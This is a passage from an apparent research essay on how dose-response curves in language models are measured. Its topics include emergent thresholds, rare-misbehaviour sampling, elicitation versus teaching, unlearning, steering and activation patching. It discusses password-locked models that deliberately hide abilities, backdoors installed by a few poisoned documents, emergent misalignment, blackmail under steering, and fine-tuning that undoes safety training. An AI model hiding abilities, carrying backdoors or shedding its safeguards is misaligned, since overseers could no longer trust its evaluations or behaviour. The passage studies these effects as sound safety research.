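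Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether thresholds come from the measurement, using arithmetic by models of the GPT-3 family. The share of completely correct answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the correct option is the most probable and none otherwise. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in image networks that got steadily better at reconstructing pictures. The networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when a reconstruction counted as a success only if its error was below a fixed cut-off.

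The same arithmetic applies to other doses. If steering makes each step of a blackmail attempt a little more likely, the rate of complete attempts can rise sharply.

The tokens in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has found the right method tends to get many tokens right together, which makes the real curve less steep than *p*^50. Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, since a password with one wrong character does not work. The jump in successful answers is then real for anyone who depends on them, but it is poor evidence that the model has acquired a new ability or tendency. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that some abilities may truly appear suddenly.

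### Always taking the likeliest token

Many experimenters have the model choose its most probable token every time, which makes results repeatable but also turns a gradual change in probability into an abrupt change in output. Suppose a model is choosing between a friendly and a hostile first word, and a small extra dose moves the log-odds of the hostile one from −0.2 to 0.2. Its probability goes from 45% to 55%. With random sampling, hostile answers become slightly more common, but if the model always takes the most probable token, they go from 0% to 100%. Multiple-choice scoring that counts only the most probable option has the same effect.

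### Too few answers to see a rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 answers, a tester who reads 400 has a 96% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If the rate rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the tester would still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none.

Researchers often report the first training checkpoint at which a model misbehaves significantly more often than a control model. Like an onset dose, that checkpoint depends on how many answers they collect. Suppose the control never misbehaves, and the other model's rate of misbehaviour is 0.01% at step 10 and doubles every ten steps. With equal numbers of answers from both models, the difference reaches significance at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test once the other model has misbehaved about six times.

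| Answers per checkpoint | Rate that gives six cases | First checkpoint with that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | step 110 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | step 70 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | step 40 |

The model is the same in every row, and nothing special happens to it at step 40, 70 or 110. The "last safe step" that Schreiber and Goldstein reported for emergent misalignment also depends partly on their sample sizes.

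One way to measure a rare behaviour is to keep sampling until it appears. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling answers until a fixed number succeed, in practice one or two, and dividing that number by the total sampled. This works at any rate above zero, but a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers takes about 10,000 samples per success, and an estimate based on one or two successes is rough. When a particular reply represents the behaviour, reading its probability directly from the model takes less computation.

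### Jumps that survive a better measure

Some jumps remain after researchers remove these effects. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small Pythia models through pretraining. They used existing checkpoints from ten versions of each model size, each started from different random weights. In one task, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, and the researchers measured the probability of the correct next token rather than counting correct answers. This probability stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump happened at a different point in each version, and in some of the smaller models it never happened.

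A gradual rise in the log-odds could still look abrupt in a plot of probabilities. A second experiment is better evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the checkpoint just after the leap into the checkpoint just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed.

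In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between training runs when the dose was the share of multiple-choice questions in the training data. They gave 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights in the last layer, then trained them on a mix of these questions and news articles. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to 0% on a test because they did not answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies fell into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at 25% (the level of random guessing) or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or more.

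The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss, which has no cut-off, so the scoring rule did not create them. A researcher who trained one copy at each dose would probably have seen a jump, but its location would have depended partly on chance. The dose changes the probability that a run succeeds. Lelle's backdoors, whose success rates varied most between runs midway up the curve, may have formed in a similar way.

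### How an average hides sudden changes

Pharmacologists have long explained how a smooth dose-response curve can come from patients who each respond either fully or not at all. Each patient has a tolerance, the smallest dose that produces a response, and tolerances differ. The height of the curve at any dose is the share of patients whose tolerance is no higher than that dose. If tolerances are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the curve is a gentle S, with 2% of patients responding at a dose of 2, 16% at 3, 50% at 4, 84% at 5 and 98% at 6.

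If half of the answers at a given dose show the behaviour, half of the prompts might always produce it and half never, or every prompt might produce it half the time. These two cases look identical with one answer per prompt but are easy to tell apart with 20, since a prompt with a 50% chance of producing the behaviour will show it in all 20 answers or in none only about twice in a million tries.

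If the model always outputs its most likely token, every prompt has a tolerance, the steering strength at which its answer flips, even if its log-odds rise linearly. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds per unit of strength, and three prompts start at −4, −6 and −8. Their answers flip at strengths of 2, 3 and 4. The width of the average curve then measures how much the prompts differ, not how gradually the model responds to any of them.

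Tolerances to steering seem to vary. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that the best strength for steering from English towards Chinese differed between activations. Some activations, mostly in the middle of a word, did not produce Chinese at any strength. If some prompts also never respond, the average curve will level off below 100% even though the rest respond completely.

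Averages over training data hide jumps too. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose loss changed similarly during training and found abrupt improvements that the smooth total loss concealed. Averaging may also explain why *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) appears to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues. It reports that tasks which seem to jump between model sizes improve smoothly during training, but it measured accuracy over whole tasks, whereas Baherwani and colleagues looked mainly at single prompts.

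Averaging over problems can change the mathematical form of a curve. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied repeated attempts at the same problem, with the number of attempts *k* as the dose. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. But earlier studies had found that the average failure rate over many problems follows a power law, which falls much more slowly.

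The average chance that every attempt fails falls slowly as attempts are added, because success rates vary widely between problems. Suppose the success rate per attempt, *p*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all *k* attempts fail is then the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1). That gives 50% after one attempt, 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred, with the hardest problems accounting for almost all of the remaining failures. For a single problem with *p* = 50%, all ten attempts would fail only 0.1% of the time.

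Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of success rates *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). Results on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests fitted this account. The exception was an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every harmful request eventually worked on it, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the decline.

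Anil and colleagues averaged over many requests before fitting their power law in the number of prompt examples. The average might follow a power law because it mixes requests that each follow a steeper curve of their own. If so, the exponent would depend partly on the set of requests, and not only on how the model learns from its prompt.

### Tests for a real threshold

| Test | Result if the measurement creates the threshold | Result if the model changes suddenly |
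|---|---|---|
| Plot log-odds or probability margins instead of rates | They rise steadily through the jump | They jump as well |
| Plot each prompt and each seed separately | Each curve is gradual | Each curve jumps, perhaps at its own dose |
| Add doses close to the jump | Intermediate responses fill the gap | The gap remains |
| Raise the dose, then lower it | The response goes back along the same curve | It may switch back at a lower dose |
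| Predict the threshold for new cases | A formula with no switch in it is enough | The prediction needs a sudden change inside the model |

A probability margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of two fixed answers, such as a right and a wrong one. Researchers should calculate log-odds and margins for each prompt before averaging, because the log-odds of an averaged rate can rise gradually even if the log-odds for every prompt jump.

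Testing more doses can make a threshold disappear, as it did for Lelle's backdoors, but it can also reveal noise. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B with direct preference optimisation at 13 values of a setting called *β*, most of them closely spaced around 0.01. Pollanen treats a larger *β* as more pressure to change, although in the standard derivation it holds the model closer to its starting point. In the main series of runs, the model's average margin on three logic questions was positive at 0.008, negative at 0.009 and positive again at 0.010 and 0.012.

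Pollanen describes a narrow band with sharp, seed-sensitive edges. But the margin fell by only 0.22 between 0.008 and 0.009. At a nearby setting, runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.22 by chance. Running several seeds at every setting would show whether the band exists.

### Raising the dose and lowering it again

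Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on the current dose. If a model has two stable states over some range of doses, it may switch at one dose as the dose rises and at a lower one as it falls, whereas a curve that is merely steep is the same in both directions.

The test is informative only if something carries over from one dose to the next. Nothing does with ordinary steering and prompting, because neither changes the weights. A new conversation at strength 2 gives the same output probabilities whether the previous one used strength 1 or 5.

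Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, built a loop in which a model switches between coexisting states. A model normally chooses one token and reads it as its next input. In Jones's loop, it instead reads an average of all tokens' representations, weighted by their probabilities. Jones varied the steering strength and the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. In some sweeps, each setting started from the state reached at a neighbouring setting. The loop produced two families of repeating text, and at 9,675 of 49,152 settings either could appear, depending on the starting state. These switches are real, but ordinary generation differs from this loop because the text keeps growing and the model chooses a single token at each step.

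Fine-tuning has lasting effects because it changes the weights. Pollanen trained some models for 200 steps at *β* = 0.01 and others for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the logic margin averaged +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second (*p* = 0.032). Pollanen describes this as hysteresis, but the second group trained for twice as long. There was no comparison group with 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could explain the difference.

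Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on misaligned answers, then on harmless ones, then on misaligned ones again. Misalignment fell back within a few steps of harmless training, however long the first stage had lasted. The third stage started from checkpoints with scores close to the original model's. Models with a longer first stage became misaligned again faster, so models that behaved alike had kept different traces of their training.

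Small samples could account for part of this. Two models that both seem almost free of misalignment might have true rates of 0.01% and 0.5%, and the second would have a head start. But Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews, where the scores did not have to be near zero. The memory therefore seems real, but it does not show a threshold, because a model that changes gradually can also keep traces of earlier training.

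### Predicting a threshold in advance

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) tried to predict thresholds for steering along a single neuron's output direction. The dose, *g*, is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the original activation. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the neuron's output direction is *g*/√(1 + *g*²). Measurements in six kinds of model matched this smooth formula to two decimal places.

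Behaviours flipped at a cosine of about 0.3 (a *g* of about 0.31), for example from English to Chinese or from addition to multiplication. The text collapsed at a *g* of 1.4 to 1.7 in Qwen and Llama models, but at 0.31 in Gemma, which left almost no range in which steering could work.

Liu then made predictions for 15 neurons that had not been used to develop the theory. The predicted cosine at which the text collapsed was off by 0.14 on average. For 11 of the 15, the theory also correctly predicted whether the neuron could control a behaviour before the text collapsed, but always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 10. So the theory predicts the dose at which text collapses reasonably well, but there is little evidence yet that it predicts which neurons control behaviour.

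Accurately predicting a threshold in new cases mainly shows that it isn't an accident of one sample or one training run. It wouldn't show that something in the model changes abruptly, because Bigelow and colleagues predicted crossover points well with a formula in which the log-odds never jump.

### Searching for transitions without choosing a trait

All of these tests need a behaviour to measure. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts a method from physics that looks for sudden changes in the text as a whole. For each possible transition point, the method pools the outputs from a few doses just below it and a few just above it, then calculates how well an ideal judge could tell which side a text came from. If a text has a probability of 3% below the point and 1% above it, the judge would be 75% sure that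 it came from below. The score is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if the judge is always certain, and a peak in the score marks a rapid change.

In one experiment, models were asked whether a number was larger than 42, and the number was varied. The score for Mistral-7B-Instruct peaked at 42, while the models without instruction training showed no peak. When the prompt was just a number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer encodes numbers in the range up to 2020 as one token and those from 2021 as two. The sudden change in the outputs would then come from how the prompt was encoded rather than from anything the models had learned about those years.

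For very short prompts, the method also found peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 of Pythia's pretraining. Each peak came from a single odd checkpoint, after which the outputs went back to roughly what they had been. Pooling more checkpoints on each side smoothed out the peaks.

This score can also peak without a switch. Suppose the log-odds of an answer rise by the same amount with every unit of dose. For small steps, the score then depends on the Fisher information, a standard measure of how fast a distribution changes, which here is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of that answer. This is about 25 times larger at *p* = 50% than at *p* = 1%, so the score peaks at the half-maximal dose even though the curve is smooth. A peak shows a sudden change in the model only if it is narrower than a steady rise in the log-odds would produce.

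## Does a small effective dose show that a disposition was already there?

A small effective dose is good evidence that a model already had an ability, as long as models known to lack that ability need a much larger dose. It is weak evidence that the model already had a disposition, because it takes very little information to get a model to do something it can already do, even if it had no prior tendency to do it.

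A small effective dose shows that a disposition was already there only if a model without it would have needed a larger dose. The equivalent assumption is plainly true of French, since nobody learns it from three sentences, so a person who speaks it fluently after hearing three sentences must have known it before. But the assumption fails for simple behaviours such as the backdoor that 250 documents installed in models that can't already have had it. Testing it requires a measure of how much a model has learned, and cases where researchers know what the model had at the start.

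### Counting what training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure in bits. It uses the same loss as before, −log *p*, but with base-2 logarithms. A loss of 4 bits means the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 in 16, and a loss of 0.5 bits means a probability of about 71%.

In one thought experiment, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so that more probable answers take fewer bits. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the next. The total length of her messages is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before training on it.

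Some of those bits would be needed even by the finished model, because it still makes errors. Subtracting them leaves the excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL estimates how much information the model absorbed from the training data and can use on new examples.

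Suppose two training runs of 100 examples each start at a loss of 4 bits per example and end at 0.5. In the fast run, the loss is 4 on the first example, 1 on the second and 0.5 on the rest, for a total of 54 bits. The finished model's losses on the same examples would total 50 bits, so the EDL is 4 bits. In the slow run, the loss falls by 0.05 with each example until it reaches 0.5. The total is about 174 bits, so the EDL is about 124. Both models end up equally good, but the second had to absorb about 31 times as much information from its examples.

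Dividing EDL by the number of examples gives a second way to tell the runs apart. The table shows what this ratio would be if each run had stopped after a given number of examples.

| Examples | 1 | 2 | 10 | 70 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run, bits per example | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Slow run, bits per example | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

EDL per example falls from the start in the fast run, but rises and then falls in the slow run. Donoway and colleagues expect the first pattern when training elicits an ability and the second when it teaches one. For example, a task may consist of many separate pieces, and a model trained on only a few of them still fails on most new questions. For such a task with *K* equally common pieces, their formula puts the peak in EDL per example at about 1.8*K* examples.

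A low EDL suggests elicitation only when it comes with a large improvement. If the training answers are random, for example, the EDL is about zero because the model learns nothing that helps with new questions.

### What the measurements found

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports these patterns in several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. A few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

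In the most convincing experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model multiplication in operator notation. They report that a later task then showed the signature of elicitation instead of teaching, and that the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the later task was the same with or without the earlier teaching, the difference in dose came from prior knowledge.

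Those thresholds concern how much information a small set of trainable weights can hold. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when the task was elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when the task was teaching. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that predicts these values.

The number of trainable parameters can also serve as the dose. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it, and the relationship followed a logistic curve.

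This kind of dose has a hard upper limit, because a hundred parameters of 32 bits each can store at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, however long the training lasts. A course in mathematics would not fit in 400 bytes, so most of any large gain in mathematical skill must come from what the other weights already held. An instruction to insult the user would fit easily, so the size limit doesn't show that a tendency to insult users was there before training.

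Early gains alone are weaker evidence that a disposition was already there. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes the view that training after pretraining mostly elicits what the model already has, on the grounds that most of the improvement comes early. It also gives the main counterexample, a mathematics dataset on which performance kept improving up to 14.3 million instructions. Learning new things usually has diminishing returns too, so a curve that is steepest at the start doesn't distinguish elicitation from new learning.

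### How few bits can mislead

A single example can settle a choice between many rules. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. Seeing a "yes" provides 3 bits of information and eliminates the other seven rules. The model can then answer any number of new questions correctly. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies, and one example shows which kind is wanted.

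(They also suggest that a label can, on average, carry more information about the rule than the label's own entropy. This is impossible, because the information that two variables share cannot exceed the entropy of either. In the example, "yes" provides 3 bits but comes up only one time in eight, and "no" provides 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, exactly the entropy of the label.)

When one example is enough for a model to find the right rule, that rule was probably already one of a few candidates. This shows that the rule was available to the model, but it shows little about how inclined the model was to follow it.

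Learning the format of the answers can also look like elicitation. Suppose each training answer reads "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", and the initial loss of 4 bits consists of 3 for the wording and 1 for the choice. After two examples the model has learned the wording and its loss has dropped to 1 bit. The curve looks like the fast run, but the model is still guessing between yes and no. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. The same precaution would help with traits, since a model trained on curt, rude replies may learn to be brief before it learns to be rude.

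EDL depends on the learning rate and other training settings, as does the number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor. With a low enough learning rate, the fast run could start to resemble the slow one. The measure so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, and it does not show how the model makes its predictions.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

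On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The weaker model, Pythia-1B, is a rough control. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained it on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, and it remained far worse, so in this case a small dose did indicate a hidden ability.

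Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, although the model already had the ability to the same degree. A choice among four equally likely options carries 2 bits of information, whereas a page of code can carry hundreds. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice examples were less informative and easier to memorise. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of dose when comparing tasks.

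Training on one subject also usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. More surprisingly, training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved accuracy in two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the model to do better, so the training must have weakened the lock.

The dose needed to unlock a model depended on how it was locked. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning. More fine-tuning on the locking data also made a model harder to unlock. The models had the same abilities, so these differences in dose came from how they were locked.

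A later study, *The Elicitation Game*, made hidden abilities harder to recover and compared methods of recovering them. Fine-tuning worked best. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but steering did not. A model's steering curve can therefore be flat even when another method brings out the ability.

Hidden abilities that arise naturally may be harder to find than those Greenblatt and colleagues studied. They trained their strong models specifically for each task, which probably made the hidden ability more accessible than one a model had learned incidentally. They also don't assume that a model possesses every ability that can be recovered from it. By their definition, a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, and a prompt containing a French dictionary would not be a fair test of whether a model knows French.

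### Facts the model half knew

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured prior knowledge instead of planting it. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was correct. They then checked the model's most probable answer after each pass through the training data.

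| Facts | Average passes to learn | Learned after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| With latent knowledge | 2.9 | 98.4% |
| Without latent knowledge | 11.4 | 69.7% |

The effect was graded, with facts that the model had got right in at least 10% of samples taking 1.0 passes on average and the other latent facts taking 3.4. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after the researchers controlled for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

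Facts that differ only in their initial probability could produce this relationship. If every pass adds the same amount to the log-odds, a fact that starts at 2% must gain 3.9 units to reach 50%, and one that starts at one in a million must gain 13.8. The second fact would need 3.5 times as many passes, which is close to the measured ratio of 3.9. "Latent" may just mean that a fact's initial probability was high enough for it to show up in 50 samples. A fact that never appeared in those samples wasn't necessarily absent, since its probability could still have been as high as about 6%.

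Fast learning is weaker evidence of prior knowledge than these averages suggest. The reported figures imply that the model showed latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 facts. Around the fourth pass, it was learning about 70 facts per pass from the much larger group of which it had shown none. Most of the facts learned within the first five passes were therefore ones for which the model had shown no latent knowledge beforehand.

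Facts that were not in the fine-tuning data provide better evidence. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on half of a second set of terms and tested it on the rest. Of 379 held-out terms that the model had initially got wrong, 22 became correct, and nearly all the improvement was among terms for which it had latent knowledge. Since the codes for these terms were not in the fine-tuning data, the model probably already had some association that fine-tuning strengthened. Fine-tuning also did damage, as 24 of the 43 codes that the model had known at the start became wrong at some point. A model that fails after fine-tuning may therefore have lost the knowledge that fine-tuning was meant to reveal.

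### Relearning what a model was made to forget

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, from a trained model. Researchers often check whether this worked by training the model on the same knowledge again. If the model recovers it quickly, they conclude that the method hid the knowledge without removing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this test lacks a baseline. We can't tell whether 100 steps is fast without knowing how long a model takes to learn the material for the first time. To avoid this problem, they split the unlearned facts into two groups, retrained on one, and tested only the other. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.

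For facts from pretraining, this retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same procedure. The attacker never supplied the answers to the test questions, so they must have still been in the weights. As a check, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some invented birthdays that it had never learned. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

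The result was different for birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, which is not far above guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, experiments on planted knowledge may be weak evidence about what pretraining leaves behind. The test can also miss facts if a method has hidden each one in a different part of the network.

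Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) provided the missing baseline for relearning speed in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, removed biology in several ways, and counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed to return to baseline performance.

| How they removed biology | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
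| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Confining biology to some of the weights, then deleting them | 92 million |

The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens, which is a small dose only in comparison with the 85 to 92 million needed by models that had seen little or no biology. The difference shows that the unlearned model had kept much of its knowledge. Deleting the weights dedicated to biology left a model with about as little knowledge of the subject as one that was never taught it.

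Other studies have recovered unlearned knowledge by training on data that contained little or none of it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and recovered a substantial part of the rest. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored performance by training on unrelated data. According to *BLUR* (2025), even loosely related text has some effect, and the effect grows as the text overlaps more with the unlearned material. Some of that growth could come from the model learning the material from the new text, so recovery from unrelated text is better evidence of hidden knowledge. Ideally, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes, the same text would restore nothing in a model retrained without the forgotten material.

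### Resistance and rebound

Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training with little data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to a property they call elasticity, which consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that a more deeply aligned model returns towards that behaviour faster when trained in the opposite direction. In their experiments, performance on the aligned behaviour dropped quickly at first and then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

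Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data. Training on a small new dataset worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the new training worsens the fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

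On this account, a small dose of training can reverse alignment because alignment training was also a small dose. The same would be true of any brief training, harmless or not, so easy reversal isn't evidence that the model is especially disposed towards bad behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the model learned all the datasets as one mixture, weighted by size, whereas real training is sequential and the latest data can have a disproportionate influence.

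A more deeply aligned model can rebound faster and still require a larger dose, so rebound is compatible with the password experiments, in which more locking made a model harder to unlock. Suppose further training halves a model's distance from its pretrained behaviour every ten examples. A model that starts 8 units away moves 4 units in the first ten examples, while one that starts 4 units away moves only 2. But the first needs 30 examples to come within 1 unit, and the second needs 20.

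### From abilities to dispositions

Most of this evidence concerns knowledge and skill, where the argument from small doses is strongest. A few demonstrations don't contain the solutions to hundreds of new programming problems, so the solutions must come from the model. A disposition concerns how readily a model produces a behaviour, which it can usually produce already. For example, almost any model can write an insult, so training it to insult people only has to change which of its possible replies it gives.

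Specifying that choice takes few bits. If a model insults users in 1% of its answers, encoding the fact that a training answer is an insult takes 6.6 bits the first time. At 0.01% it takes 13.3 bits, and at 50% it takes 1. The measure partly restates the baseline rate, but the few extra bits for a rarer behaviour are trivial compared with the number needed to teach a skill. EDL would probably classify the training as elicitation whether the behaviour was rare or common beforehand.

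Small doses can also push the same model in opposite directions. If 20 examples make a neutral model blunt and 20 others make it flattering, then by this argument it was already disposed to both. The model can behave either way, but it may not have tended towards either before training.

Some researchers remove the difference by definition. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. They also use "capability" and "behavior" interchangeably. The definition works well enough for mathematics, because a single steering direction can't contain the solutions to many different problems. For example, a direction taken from a larger model raised Qwen1.5-7B's math accuracy from 8.0% to 20.1%. For traits, the same definition would make almost every style of speech latent in almost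 every model.

A better test would compare the dose for the suspected trait with the doses for other traits that are equally simple and equally rare at the start. If one of them needed an unusually small dose, that would require an explanation. Draganov and colleagues' experiment on admired public figures came close to this test but did not fully control for starting rates.

Another approach would adapt Deeb and Roger's split by training a model on one behaviour and testing for others that the examples don't imply. Historical dates can be chosen so that one reveals nothing about another, but traits can't be separated this way. Emergent misalignment looks like a suitable case because bad code contains nothing explicit about politics, but if the persona account is right, a model could infer cruelty from carelessness without having been disposed to either before training.

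In the cleanest comparison, researchers would train a disposition into one of two copies of a model, suppress it until both copies behaved alike even in very large samples, and then measure the dose that brings it out in each. Huang and colleagues' finding that models with longer misaligned training relapsed faster is a step toward this comparison. For a disposition acquired in pretraining, researchers would have to pretrain the second model on a corpus without the relevant text, as in the biology experiment. This is expensive and requires knowing which text to leave out.

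## Does steering reveal a disposition or create the behaviour?

Steering can reveal an existing disposition or create the behaviour, and a smooth dose-response curve is compatible with both. Strong enough steering can act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, or damage the processing behind the model's safeguards. The case for an existing disposition is stronger when researchers choose the direction in advance, remove it as well as add it, and compare it with random directions.

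### A pathway that normally does nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can produce the expected behaviour without altering the part of a network that normally produces it. They studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input.

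Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number *x* it receives. Its three internal units, A, B and C, hold the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is 2B + C. Unit A varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit B could affect the output but is always zero, so C alone carries the signal.

With an input of 1, units A, B and C hold 1, 0 and 1. Suppose an experimenter patches in the value that the direction halfway between A and B has for an input of 5. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output that an input of 5 would give, even though unit C did not change. The patched value came from unit A's response to the input, but it changed the output through unit B, which is normally idle.

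Steering can also work through unit B, since adding 2 to it raises the output from 1 to 5. A difference-of-means vector would not change B, because B has the same value for every input, but a vector that researchers optimise to change the output could easily do so. Vectors built from a model's own activations are safer in this respect.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, and which stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the next word should be "Mary". Patching one direction inside layer 8 reduced the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing that part of the layer's weights with random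 numbers, which can't have stored anything about names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks spread information over many units, and that discarding the inert part of a direction can make a sound direction fail the test. When they test unit C, the sound direction in the three-unit network, only 20% of the effect survives. They get this figure because they leave the shortened direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it. With rescaling, the full effect survives for both unit C and the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40%, more than unit C. So the test can't identify the sound direction in this example, which supports the reply's conclusion but not its arithmetic.

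Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of the model contribute to choosing the name, so a patch that removes half of the log-odds matters.

The problem is less serious for most steering experiments, which act on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Signals from earlier layers have to pass through it, so they can't bypass the intervention. In GPT-2, patching along a direction in the residual stream cut the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one by 140.7%, enough to make the wrong name more likely. The cut was still 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the relevant later components. But patching uses values that occur on real inputs, while steering can add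 amounts that never occur.

### Random pushes can weaken refusals

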